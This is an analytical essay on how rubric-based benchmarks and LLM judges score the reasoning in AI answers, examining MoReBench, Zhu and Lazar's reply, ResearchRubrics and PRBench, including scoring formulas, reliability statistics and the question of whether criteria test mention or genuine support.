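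Some rubrics check which issues an answer raises and what it concludes, but not the reasoning that connects them. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), graders check whether an answer to a Korean court case covers each legal issue and reaches the correct conclusion on it. Two groups of lawyers agreed strongly when they applied this rubric. It records much more about an answer than the final verdict does, but an answer can still pass both checks on an issue while giving a bad reason for the right conclusion.

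### Most questions have more than one good argument

Even a criterion about support has to specify which arguments count. Suppose a third answer, answer C, tells the daughter to give her father a week to speak to the doctor himself, and to call the doctor if he doesn't. It argues that this lets him keep some control over the decision, and that she won't have gone behind his back. This deals with his request for secrecy at least as thoughtfully as answer B does. But answer C would fail a criterion modelled on answer B, such as "argues that his request for secrecy cannot settle the matter because strangers also bear the risk", because it doesn't make that argument.

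The writer could instead use a general criterion, such as number 10 in the example rubric, "explains why the recommendation holds despite the strongest point against it". Answer C can then pass, but so might "I know he asked you to keep this private, but safety has to come first". That sentence mentions the objection and asserts that safety outweighs it, but gives no reason. A lenient judge could still accept it because it is phrased as a reply to the objection.

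Sadler proposes a two-part test for a set of criteria. Every outstanding piece of work should excel on all the criteria, and no mediocre piece should do well on all of them. Specific criteria tend to fail the first part, and general criteria tend to fail the second. He reports that experienced university markers encounter both kinds of mismatch, and that many adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. His evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, and he doesn't say which kind of mismatch is more common.

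RubricBench contains some evidence that model-written criteria are too specific. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how strict and how necessary 732 model-written and 574 human criteria were. It gave the highest strictness rating to 12.8 per cent of the model-written criteria and 7.7 per cent of the human ones. It rated 13.7 per cent of the model-written criteria and 8.4 per cent of the human ones as strict but unnecessary. For example, when a user asked for a program to translate database queries, a model-written rubric required a particular software library the user had never mentioned. An equally good program that used another library would lose credit. The differences are modest and come from one model's ratings.

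A rubric writer can avoid some of these errors by listing several acceptable arguments and adding "or another of equal strength". This works well for an exam question with three or four standard solutions. On an open question the list will be incomplete, so the judge will often have to assess the strength of an unlisted argument, which the specific criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Mention is easier to detect than support

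A judge can check whether an answer mentions a driving assessment just by finding the passage, but to check whether the assessment supports the advice, it has to follow the argument and consider whether the advice could still be wrong. Judges are therefore probably better at the first task, though the available evidence is mostly indirect.

The most informative experiment, in Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with any criteria and levels of achievement that the examiners published. With this full rubric, raising a judge's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by at most 0.006 of full marks. Stronger, more expensive judges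 gave almost the same scores as weaker, cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions and had the same judges grade the same answers again. To measure reliability, he used the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

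The second term in the denominator is variation caused by some judges being more generous than others. The third is the remaining variation, such as when a judge is unusually harsh on one answer. An ICC of 1 means that the choice of judge makes no difference to the scores, and 0 means that none of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers.

The ICC can fall even when judges disagree no more than before. Suppose the three variances are 0.040, 0.001 and 0.004, which gives an ICC of 0.89. If the judges start giving all the answers similar marks, the first variance might fall to 0.008. With the other two unchanged, the ICC would then be only 0.62.

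| Guidance for the judge | Reliability (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges kept the official answer. Without the official answer, reliability fell sharply and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell answers apart on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but where they could check an answer only against the official one, the spread of scores fell to about a third. More reasoning effort also began to bring their scores closer to those they had given with full guidance.

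This fits the idea that judges are reliable when they can compare an answer with a known solution and less reliable when they have to evaluate it themselves. It seems to conflict with RubricBench, where human criteria greatly improved accuracy. The likely explanation is that an official answer to an exam question already contains most of what the criteria ask for. The judges in RubricBench had no such answer, so the criteria gave them information they couldn't get elsewhere.

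Lin's result may not extend to questions without official answers. An official answer to a geography question largely settles what counts as correct, whereas a reference answer to the daughter's question would contain only one of several good arguments. If answer B were the reference, a judge could mark answer C down merely for being different. Three of the 12 questions were essays, the closest thing in the test to an extended justification, and they had no official answers. The six configurations' essay scores stayed within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had. Lin acknowledges that either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Only five of the 12 questions produced real differences between answers, so the finding that criteria are redundant rests on very few cases.

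No human marked any of the answers, and a group of judges can be reliable but wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the three model judges agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did. The models and the humans ranked the three experimental set-ups in the same order, but the models' individual judgements were a poor substitute for the humans'. An ICC of 0.888 shows that the judges are interchangeable, but a human examiner might have given different marks.

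In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges that graded language quality were most accurate on cohesion, where each level is described by features that a reader can point to. They were least accurate on grammar, where the levels differ only in words such as "many", "some" and "few or no". This suggests that judges do better with visible features than with matters of degree, although another judging system did best on syntax. Neither cohesion nor grammar is about whether reasons support a conclusion.

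Judges also make mistakes with good rubrics. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. On the sample of 100 pairs, Gemini was right on 83 per cent with human rubrics, compared with 92 per cent for people. That nine-point gap is much smaller than the loss from using a bad rubric, so on this benchmark the choice of criteria matters more than the judge's errors in applying them.

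The agreement between judges and experts on PRBench is only limited evidence that judges can assess support. Its rubrics include criteria about reasoning, but Akyürek and colleagues pooled the verdicts on all criteria before calculating agreement. If most of the criteria check whether a fact or figure is present, high agreement on those could hide low agreement on the rest. LMCA is a better test because it directly tests judgments about the quality of arguments, and the leading models are still closing in on its estimated ceiling. The claim about judges is therefore the most likely of the four claims in the case against checklists to become outdated.

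### Adding criteria about reasoning

If a rubric ignores reasoning, its writer can add criteria about it, which clearly helps. With only the eight coverage criteria, answer A would score 1 and answer B 0.5. Adding the two justification criteria reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.09. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, scores answers on ten dimensions, including how well they apply legal rules to the facts (subsumption) and whether they concentrate on the most important issues. *MoReBench*, a benchmark for moral reasoning, has a component for logical process. These examples show that rubrics can include reasoning.

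Sadler argues that adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem. When a marker divides a judgement into parts, the relations between them are lost, and someone has to restore them. Splitting "good reasoning" into relevance, coherence and depth can also cause double counting, even if it might look more precise. Markers told him that after scoring several criteria, the remaining ones often seemed to have nothing left to measure. He also argues that experts recognise some qualities they can't put into words, so no list can include them.

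The value of an added criterion depends on how specific it is. A criterion that describes a particular inference is relatively easy to apply, but its writer has to know in advance which inference matters, and it may penalise answers that argue differently. A general criterion such as "The stated reasons support the recommendation" avoids these problems because any good argument can satisfy it, but it gives the judge almost no guidance. The judge is in effect giving a small holistic grade within the checklist, and a judge that accepts empty assurances will accept them here too.

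A yes-or-no verdict also fits this kind of criterion badly, because support comes in degrees. An answer with a barely adequate argument and one with an excellent argument can both pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own yes-or-no criteria sacrifice nuance to make checking easier. A scale like LMCA's would preserve more of the difference if the judge can apply it as accurately to a whole answer as to a single critique.

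## The low score for logical process in moral reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning criteria on a large scale, grading 14 models on moral dilemmas similar to the daughter's question about her father. The rubric component for reasoning, "logical process", had the lowest average score of the five. Zhu and Lazar (2026) replied in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that much of the shortfall comes from how the criteria are written. Judging between the two papers requires knowing what the criteria test and how the scores are calculated.

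### The dilemmas and the criteria

The benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas. In just under 60 per cent of them, a person needs advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI system has to decide for itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, or 23 per dilemma on average. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could add or change criteria. Weights run from +3, for something whose absence makes an answer fundamentally flawed, to −3, for an error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning.

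Each criterion belongs to one of five components:

| Component | What its criteria are meant to test | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | whether the answer finds the relevant considerations and states its assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | whether it explains how the considerations interact and lead to its conclusion | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | whether it makes the available actions and their implications clear | 16.1% |
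| Clear process | whether its reasoning is clear, systematic and well supported | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

The definition of logical process comes close to justification quality. It covers how much importance an answer gives each consideration and why, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the components overlap. The instructions describe a criterion that fits several components as highly desirable, yet the expert must label it with only one.

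Experts also had to write criteria that were highly specific to the dilemma but that most good answers would meet, whichever line of argument they took. It is hard to do both, and the dispute with Zhu and Lazar is largely about how often the experts failed to do the second.

### From verdicts to scores

Component scores on this benchmark are percentages. An answer satisfies a criterion with a positive weight by meeting it, and a criterion that describes a fault by not committing the fault. An answer that satisfies five of seven logical-process criteria therefore scores 71. The weights matter only for the total score, for which Chiu and colleagues print this formula:

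$$s = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(p_j)\, r_j\, p_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $\operatorname{sgn}(p_j)$ is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, and $r_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. The formula can't be right as printed. Multiplying a weight by its own sign always gives a positive number, so faults are scored as if they were merits. An answer that gave the harmful advice described by a −3 criterion would gain 3 points, and an answer that avoided it would lose 3. The formula also allows values as low as −1, although Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100. In their appendix on the formula, they explain why it differs from HealthBench's but don't correct the signs.

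The intended score is almost certainly the share of the total weight that an answer satisfies, counting every weight as positive in the denominator. Zhu and Lazar, who reused the data, describe this rule in words, and the published numbers fit it. The average of GPT-5's five component scores, weighted by the number of criteria in each, is about 59, close to its reported total of 61.3. On a scale from −100 to 100, the same results would give about 19.

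This rule gives an answer credit for faults it doesn't contain. Faults account for about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank page would score about 10 out of 100, while HealthBench would give it 0. The newer rule has the advantage of separating a useless answer from one that is both useless and harmful. HealthBench would give both 0 because its scale stops there.

### How far to trust the verdicts

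The judge was GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. To test it, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently grade three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, which required 7,176 verdicts from each expert. They took the verdicts of one expert, chosen at random, as correct and measured the judge against them with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the proportion of the judge's "met" verdicts that the expert shares, and $R$ is the proportion of the expert's "met" verdicts that the judge shares. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for "met", calculated from $P$ and $R$, with the equivalent score for "not met". The judge scored 77.2, compared with 74.9 for the second expert. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the judge, at 77.9, but cost about 80 times as much.

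Chiu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the two experts and call this excellent agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the second expert's F1 of 74.9. For yes-or-no verdicts, macro-F1 is always close to $(1+\kappa)/2$, so a kappa of 0.75 should produce an F1 of about 87. An F1 of 74.9 implies a kappa of about 0.5, a little below the agreement between experts on PRBench. Either one figure is wrong or they describe different sets of verdicts. The judge still predicts one expert's verdicts about as well as another expert does, but the experts may disagree more than the reported kappa suggests.

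None of these figures is broken down by component. Logical process will score too low if the judge overlooks inferences more often than facts, and too high if it accepts empty assurances.

Chiu and colleagues also tested the rubrics. For 30 dilemmas, six experts each wrote arguments of about 500 words at three levels of quality, imitating a middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher. The scores of the three levels differed significantly. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group's best arguments. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma.

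The test is much less informative about reasoning. The experts had instructions to ignore important considerations in the low-quality arguments and to analyse all of them in the high-quality ones, so a rubric that measured only coverage would also have separated the levels. A better test would compare texts that raise the same points but differ in how well they connect those points to the conclusion.

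### The scores

Many models write out a "thinking trace", a stretch of intermediate reasoning, before giving a final answer. Chiu and colleagues graded both, but their main results are about the traces. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Component | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical process | 47.9 | 64.9 |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1 | 73.0 |
| Identifying | 52.7 | 68.9 |
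| Clear process | 53.6 | 72.1 |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1 | 85.1 |

The paper's text gives lower averages for the traces, 41.5 for logical process and 77.5 for harmless outcome, but the individual models' scores average 47.9 and 81.1. A summary by Scale Labs, part of a company that helped create the benchmark, also puts harmless outcome above 80 per cent. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

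On traces, logical process scored 33 points below harmless outcome but only 5 points below identifying. On final answers, it scored 4 points below identifying. All 14 models did worse on logical process than on identifying, in both their traces and their answers. In six models' traces, however, including those of both Claude models, helpful outcome scored even lower than logical process.

The trace averages also mix two kinds of text. Developers of open models release the actual trace, while OpenAI, Google and others tend to release a generated summary. On logical process, the eight closed models averaged 42.3 for their traces and the six open models averaged 55.4, but the gap shrank to about 4 points for final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, scored 26.9 for its trace and 67.5 for its final answer. A summary can omit steps that a criterion requires, so the overall trace average of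 47.9 partly reflects what companies choose to show.

Traces do affect the final decision. Chiu and colleagues replaced models' traces with arguments by experts and recorded whether the models changed their choice of action. The models changed it less than 10 per cent of the time when the argument supported their original choice, and between 81 and 92 per cent of the time when it supported the opposite action. But someone asking for advice reads the answer, and answers score an average of 64.9 for logical process.

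Whether even that score is low depends on how well people do. The philosophers' best arguments, which were about as long as the models' traces, scored 0.53 and 0.55. If those figures are on the same scale as the models' totals, the experts did about as well as the average trace (55.0) and much worse than the average final answer (72.3). But if the formula produced values between −1 and 1, 0.53 corresponds to about 77 out of 100, and the experts scored higher than both. The first reading is more likely, because Chiu and colleagues say they used the same formula for the experts as for the models. They don't report the experts' component scores, so we can't tell whether logical process was also the philosophers' weakest component.

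### Other reasons for a low component score

A lower score on one rubric component than on another doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at what that component measures, because its criteria may be harder to meet. Similarly, a pupil may get a lower mark in chemistry than in history because the chemistry exam was harder.

Harmless outcome is the easiest component to score well on, because an answer can earn much of the score by saying nothing. In the one complete rubric that Chiu and colleagues print, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue after a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. The two criteria for harmless outcome penalise an answer for recommending that the team leave Alex behind and for claiming that one option is universally correct. A blank answer would therefore score 100 per cent on harmless outcome and 0 on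 logical process. For this reason, the 33-point gap between the components doesn't show that developers have taught models safety at the expense of reasoning, which is what both the paper and Scale Labs suggest.

Length also matters, because a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. For the final answers, the correlation between a model's average length and its logical-process score is 0.79, but it drops to 0.22 without the two Claude models, which wrote by far the shortest answers and had the lowest scores. Extra length should help with components that reward including statements, such as logical process, and do little for harmless outcome, which mostly rewards avoiding them. Consistent with this, logical-process scores are 17 points higher in the final answers than in the much shorter traces, while harmless-outcome scores are only 4 points higher.

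Chiu and colleagues try to correct the totals for length by multiplying each model's score by 1,000 and dividing by its average number of characters. This reverses much of the ranking. GPT-5's traces drop from 61.3 to 15.7, while Claude Opus 4.1's, which are a third as long, drop from 50.9 to 40.0 and move into first place. The correction favors short answers too much. A model that answered every dilemma with a 100-character refusal would get about 10 points for avoiding faults, which the correction would raise to nearly 100. Chiu and colleagues don't correct the component scores for length.

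The wording of the criteria can also make one component harder to satisfy than another. In the Himalayan rubric, an answer meets one identifying criterion by recognising that several moral issues are involved. To meet one of the logical-process criteria, it must explain that turning back could jeopardise a treatment for hypoxia that might save several lives. A good answer could easily omit this explanation, because the leader can see that the research is valuable without it.

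A more serious problem is that the logical-process criteria in this rubric hardly test logic. There are seven of them, and each names one possible consequence:

- losing the chance of a treatment for hypoxia
- danger to the other climbers, if even the strongest has fallen ill
- the burden of caring for Alex if the illness gets worse
- loss of grant money
- damage to the researchers' reputation if the project fails
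- failure of the project because a team member is ill
- damage to one's reputation from pushing on at a colleague's expense

An answer could list all seven, as answer A lists its eight points, and score 100 per cent on logical process without connecting any of them to a recommendation. The criterion that does require an answer to show how its reasoning justifies its conclusion is labelled "helpful outcome". The criteria about weighing competing values and about whether the conclusion fits the values in the analysis are labelled "identifying".

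The only other logical-process criterion printed in the paper has the same form. It comes from a dilemma about an AI chess tutor whose pupils rely on it too much, and it requires the answer to consider that stunted thinking will lead to worse tournament results. Chiu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this criterion and GPT-5-mini passed. But GPT-5-mini's trace contains only the coaches' worry about critical thinking, which was already in the question, and a note that a championship is near. It doesn't include the prediction that the pupils will play worse. If this is a typical pass, the judge is accepting reasoning that includes the premises of an inference but not its conclusion.

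Eight criteria out of more than 5,000 can't establish what the whole component contains, but the scores support the same conclusion. Across the 14 models' traces, the correlation between the scores for identifying and for logical process is 0.99. Better models could be better at both, but if logical process tested a separate skill, at least a few models would probably notice many considerations and connect them badly, and none of them do.

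The results for larger models also suggest that the rubrics reward models for writing out their reasoning. Chiu and colleagues found that a small or mid-sized model had the highest total score in every model family they tested, and they suggest that larger models carry out more steps without writing them down. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong, also lists the rubrics' preference for explicit mention as a limitation. The total scores barely correlate with scores on mathematics, coding or general knowledge tests. Chiu and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning is a separate ability, but the correlation could also be this low if the rubrics measure how much a model writes down.

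### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: noticing the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They argue that the benchmark underestimates models because open questions don't bring out everything a model knows, and because many of the criteria are too narrow.

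They first asked models to do the experts' task of writing a rubric for each dilemma. For 100 dilemmas, a judge checked whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as an item in the model's rubric. The table shows the weighted percentage of the human criteria that each model captured, next to the score of its ordinary answers under the human rubrics.

| Model | Human criteria captured | Score of its answers |
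|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that a model can think of considerations it leaves out of an answer. It is weak evidence about reasoning, since a model can list criteria without weighing them or reaching a conclusion. The small models also did suspiciously well. Mistral 7B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its answers scored 18 points lower. Perhaps even weak models can identify the relevant considerations, or perhaps the judge was lenient about what counts as the same point. Checking the human criteria against lists written for unrelated dilemmas would show how often the judge reports a match regardless of the dilemma, but Zhu and Lazar report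 no such control.

They then counted the criteria that only one side had written. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the humans, they found 5,748 cases where a model's criterion had no human counterpart and 2,542 where a human's criterion had no model counterpart. Part of this difference arises because some models wrote longer lists than the humans did. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and had the highest ratio of model-only to human-only criteria, 4.4 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the humans, 23, and had the lowest ratio, 1.6 to 1.

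The difference was much larger for criteria about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. One such criterion requires an answer to connect the facts and moral considerations it identifies to the action it proposes. The models contributed 816 of these criteria and the humans 102. They make up 14 per cent of all the model-only criteria and 4 per cent of the human-only ones, so the models' longer lists can't explain the whole difference.

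The count of 102 leaves out any such criterion that a model also wrote, and it could include the same human criterion up to 11 times, once for each model, so it isn't the total number the philosophers wrote. The Himalayan rubric alone has two. A criterion this general is easy to write, because nearly the same sentence fits every dilemma, and like other general criteria it gives the judge little guidance. Still, the models' rubrics include this requirement, which gives logical process its name, more often than the philosophers' rubrics do.

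### Matched criteria

To find out whether the human criteria are stricter, Zhu and Lazar matched human-written criteria with model-written ones that made roughly the same point, and applied both to the same answer. They found 5,181 pairs across 100 dilemmas. Answers met the human criterion 81.4 per cent of the time and the model's criterion 89.4 per cent of the time. In 651 of the 887 cases where the verdicts differed, the answer met the model's criterion but failed the human one.

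The gap was 4 points for pairs with the most similar wording and 12 for pairs with the least similar, so some of it comes from comparing different requirements. The same model also seems to have written both the criterion and the answer, and a model's answers probably mention the same things its criteria require.

In some pairs, the human criterion is unreasonably worded. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The human criterion requires the answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane" home for the dog. The model's criterion requires the answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory suits it. The same answer failed the human criterion and passed the model's, although they test almost the same thing.

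A different kind of pair comes from a case in which a research leader is deciding whether to retract a paper over the first author's objections. The human criterion requires the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's criterion requires it only to acknowledge the legal risks. Again the answer failed the first and passed the second. The stricter criterion tests whether the answer uses a consideration or only mentions it, which is what a criterion about justification should test. Zhu and Lazar cite compound conditions like this one as a reason human criteria score too low.

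The matched pairs explain only part of the shortfall. Each answer has about five pairs, while a human rubric has about 23 criteria. Answers met 81.4 per cent of the matched human criteria but averaged a total of 70.9 under the full human rubrics, so they probably did worse on the criteria outside the pairs.

### What the rewrite changed

Rewriting the human criteria had the largest effect. GPT-5.4 checked whether each of the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas followed the instruction that most good answers should be able to meet it. It proposed a new version of each criterion that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced the proposal. This changed 5,043 criteria, or 44 per cent. When the judge graded the same answers again, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

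Zhu and Lazar are right that many of the original criteria were too narrow. One requires an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward". Another requires it to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. A thoughtful answer could omit both, so their absence is poor evidence of bad reasoning. When three models checked a sample of criteria for generality, all three ranked the human rubrics last of 15 sources, the opposite of what RubricBench found about model-written rubrics. The figure of 44 per cent is less certain. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models, all three agreed in rejecting only 24 per cent of the human criteria, and no philosopher took part in the check.

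But the new versions may be too easy to satisfy. The replacement for the criterion about precedent requires the answer to address the significance of the therapist's recommendation and consider the user's reasons for hesitating, which almost any relevant answer will do. It no longer requires the argument about precedent, but it has the same weight as the original criterion.

The scores of five models, which Zhu and Lazar broke down further, make this worry more concrete:

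| Criteria | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 52–59% met | 94–97% met |
| Left unchanged | 84–88% met | 85–88% met |

The unchanged criteria had already passed the check for generality, so they indicate how often models meet a criterion that isn't too narrow. If the rewrite had only removed unfair narrowness, models should have met the rewritten criteria about as often, but the rate was about 9 points higher. The unchanged criteria might cover harder matters, but the simpler explanation is that some of the rewritten ones now check little more than whether an answer mentions a topic.

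The scores of small models don't show whether the rewrite made the criteria too easy. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored almost the same as GPT-5.4 both before the rewrite (69.7 and 70.2) and after it (89.0 and 89.9), so neither version of the rubrics separated the two models. On LMCA, where models have to judge arguments, small and large models differ widely. Judging arguments is a different task from producing them, but this gap makes it less likely that a 4B model reasons about moral questions as well as a frontier model does.

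The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 11.7 points to 7.6. The old criteria may have unfairly lowered every model's score, or the new ones may hardly test anything. Scores also bunch together as they approach 100. Relative to the best model, however, the worst model failed more after the rewrite. It left about 1.9 times as much of the weight unsatisfied, up from about 1.5 times before.

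A judge could test this directly by using the rewritten criteria to regrade the low-, medium- and high-quality arguments that Chiu and colleagues already have for 30 dilemmas. If the low-quality arguments, which imitate a middle-school pupil, also scored close to 90, the new criteria would be measuring little more than whether an argument mentions the relevant points. If the three levels still received clearly different scores, Zhu and Lazar's case would be much stronger, although the gap could partly reflect differences in coverage.

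Zhu and Lazar claim less about the last of their four abilities than about the others. They accept that their results don't show whether a model's recommendation fits its own weighing of the considerations. To find out, a grader would have to check answers for fallacies and for consistency with their main argument, and they think current rubrics can't do this. They also say that a model could do well on prepared dilemmas but fail in messier situations where it has to notice what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue that existing evaluations may not adequately test the moral reasoning needed in real use. The reply therefore gives good reason not to treat the low scores as proof of poor reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning is good, even with the high scores after the rewrite.

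Newer models did no better overall on the original human rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0, up from 65.5 for Opus 4.1, but GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, down from 73.2 for GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6, down from about 75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar report only total scores for these models on both the original and rewritten criteria, so we don't know whether logical process is still the weakest component on either.

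## Reasoning components in research reports, professional advice and exams

Logical process had the lowest average score on MoReBench's moral dilemmas, although the wording of the criteria and the length of the texts explain part of that result. Researchers have also reported weak reasoning in research reports, legal and financial advice, and business decisions. But the rubric components they used test different things, from mentioning a treatment's side effects to showing a formula. A low score on some of these components is weak evidence of whether an answer's reasons support its conclusion. A study of economics exam answers gives clearer evidence, because it grades whether the reasoning is correct separately from whether the answer follows from it.

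### Research reports

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web, read many pages and write a long report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, made by Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, on 101 tasks in fields from business planning to history. People wrote all 2,593 rubric criteria without help from a language model. One person drafted each task and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third gave them a final review. The writers had a strong background in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but they weren't specialists in the subject of every question.

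When the judge gave half credit for partly satisfied criteria, Google's agent scored 67.7 per cent, OpenAI's 66.4 and Perplexity's 56.6. Without half credit, the scores were 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7.

The rubrics have six components: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. Sharma and colleagues report that "implicit reasoning" and synthesis together account for 45 to 50 per cent of all failures, while explicit factual retrieval and communication have "failure rates" below 20 per cent. These figures could easily give the impression that agents fail about half of the reasoning criteria. But what the paper calls a failure rate is a component's share of a task's failures, averaged over tasks:

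$$\text{average share} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{a_1}{b_1} + \frac{a_2}{b_2} + \dots + \frac{a_m}{b_m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks that have criteria from the component, $a_i$ is how many of those criteria the report fails on task $i$, and $b_i$ is how many criteria it fails on that task across all components. A failure rate in the usual sense would divide by the number of criteria in the component instead. The two measures can rank components in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 24 criteria:

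| Component | Criteria | Failed | Failure rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 14 | 7 | 50% | 58% |
| Explicit requirements | 8 | 3 | 38% | 25% |
| Communication quality | 2 | 2 | 100% | 17% |

The report fails every communication criterion, but communication has the smallest share of failures because it has only two criteria. Implicit and explicit requirements make up most of the real rubrics, so implicit requirements would produce many failures even if agents found them no harder than the other criteria. The paper is also inconsistent, since its discussion section attributes the same 45 to 50 per cent to implicit criteria alone. The low figure for explicit retrieval is more informative, if it refers to the explicit requirements, because a component with many of the criteria but few of the failures must have a low failure rate. The agents therefore probably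 do well on what the user directly asks for.

The term "implicit reasoning" is also misleading, because the component measures coverage. An implicit requirement is a point that a well-informed reader would expect although the user didn't ask for it, such as the side effects or costs of a medical treatment. Answer A, the list of eight points about the father's driving, would do well on this component. Synthesis is closer to justification, because it requires a report to connect its sources and draw conclusions from them instead of listing facts. Use of references also partly tests support, because its criteria can include whether a cited source backs up the claim.

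Each criterion is either mandatory, meaning that a report is inadequate without it, or optional. For implicit requirements, most failures were on optional criteria. Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents meet basic unstated expectations but miss the finer points that distinguish professional work. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if most implicit criteria were optional. For synthesis, most failures were on mandatory criteria. Those failures are more serious, and they are the benchmark's best evidence of weak justification.

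Models sometimes miss a larger share of the critical criteria than of the minor ones. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five deliberately difficult clinical scenarios. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the least important criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of the critical ones, and all three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. A middling total can therefore hide failures on the most important points, though five hard cases can't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

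Sharma and colleagues also compared tasks by the number of dependent steps they require, which avoids the problem of how to label criteria. Scores fell as tasks went from one step to two or three, and again at four or more. Scores also fell as tasks covered more topics, but less steeply. These agents seem to struggle with long chains of reasoning, although the tasks with the most steps also had the longest prompts and may have been harder in other ways.

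The synthesis scores are somewhat less reliable than the others. Nine people checked the judges' verdicts and disagreed slightly more often per criterion on synthesis and references than on the other components. This is some direct evidence that judges are better at detecting a mention than at assessing whether a claim is supported.

### Legal and financial advice

PRBench, the set of legal and financial questions, has more specialised rubrics. A second professional reviewed and edited each one, and an automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules. Experts who hadn't written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", with a reason, and agreed with 93.9 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the criteria are accurate and relevant, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because experts who judge criteria one at a time may not notice that one about reasoning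 is missing.

The best of 20 models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the harder half of the tasks, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues chose that half because the same models had done worst on it, so its scores were bound to be lower.

Akyürek and colleagues found that models did better on following instructions and giving practical advice than on process transparency, correctness and the diligence expected in each profession. The models often reached correct conclusions through "incomplete or opaque reasoning processes".

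The finance component for process transparency covers both incomplete and opaque reasoning, which are different faults. An answer based on a sound calculation fails the component if it doesn't show the calculation. That omission is a defect in professional advice, but it doesn't mean the model reasoned badly.

In law, the component closest to justification is the application of law to the facts. Its guiding question is what the law requires or permits in the given situation, so an answer could meet some of its criteria by stating the right outcome without saying why. Akyürek and colleagues don't name it among the strongest or the weakest components. Other components also include criteria about explanation. In the task about a bank's liquid assets, for example, the criterion for explaining a collateral upgrade belongs to practical utility, one of the stronger components.

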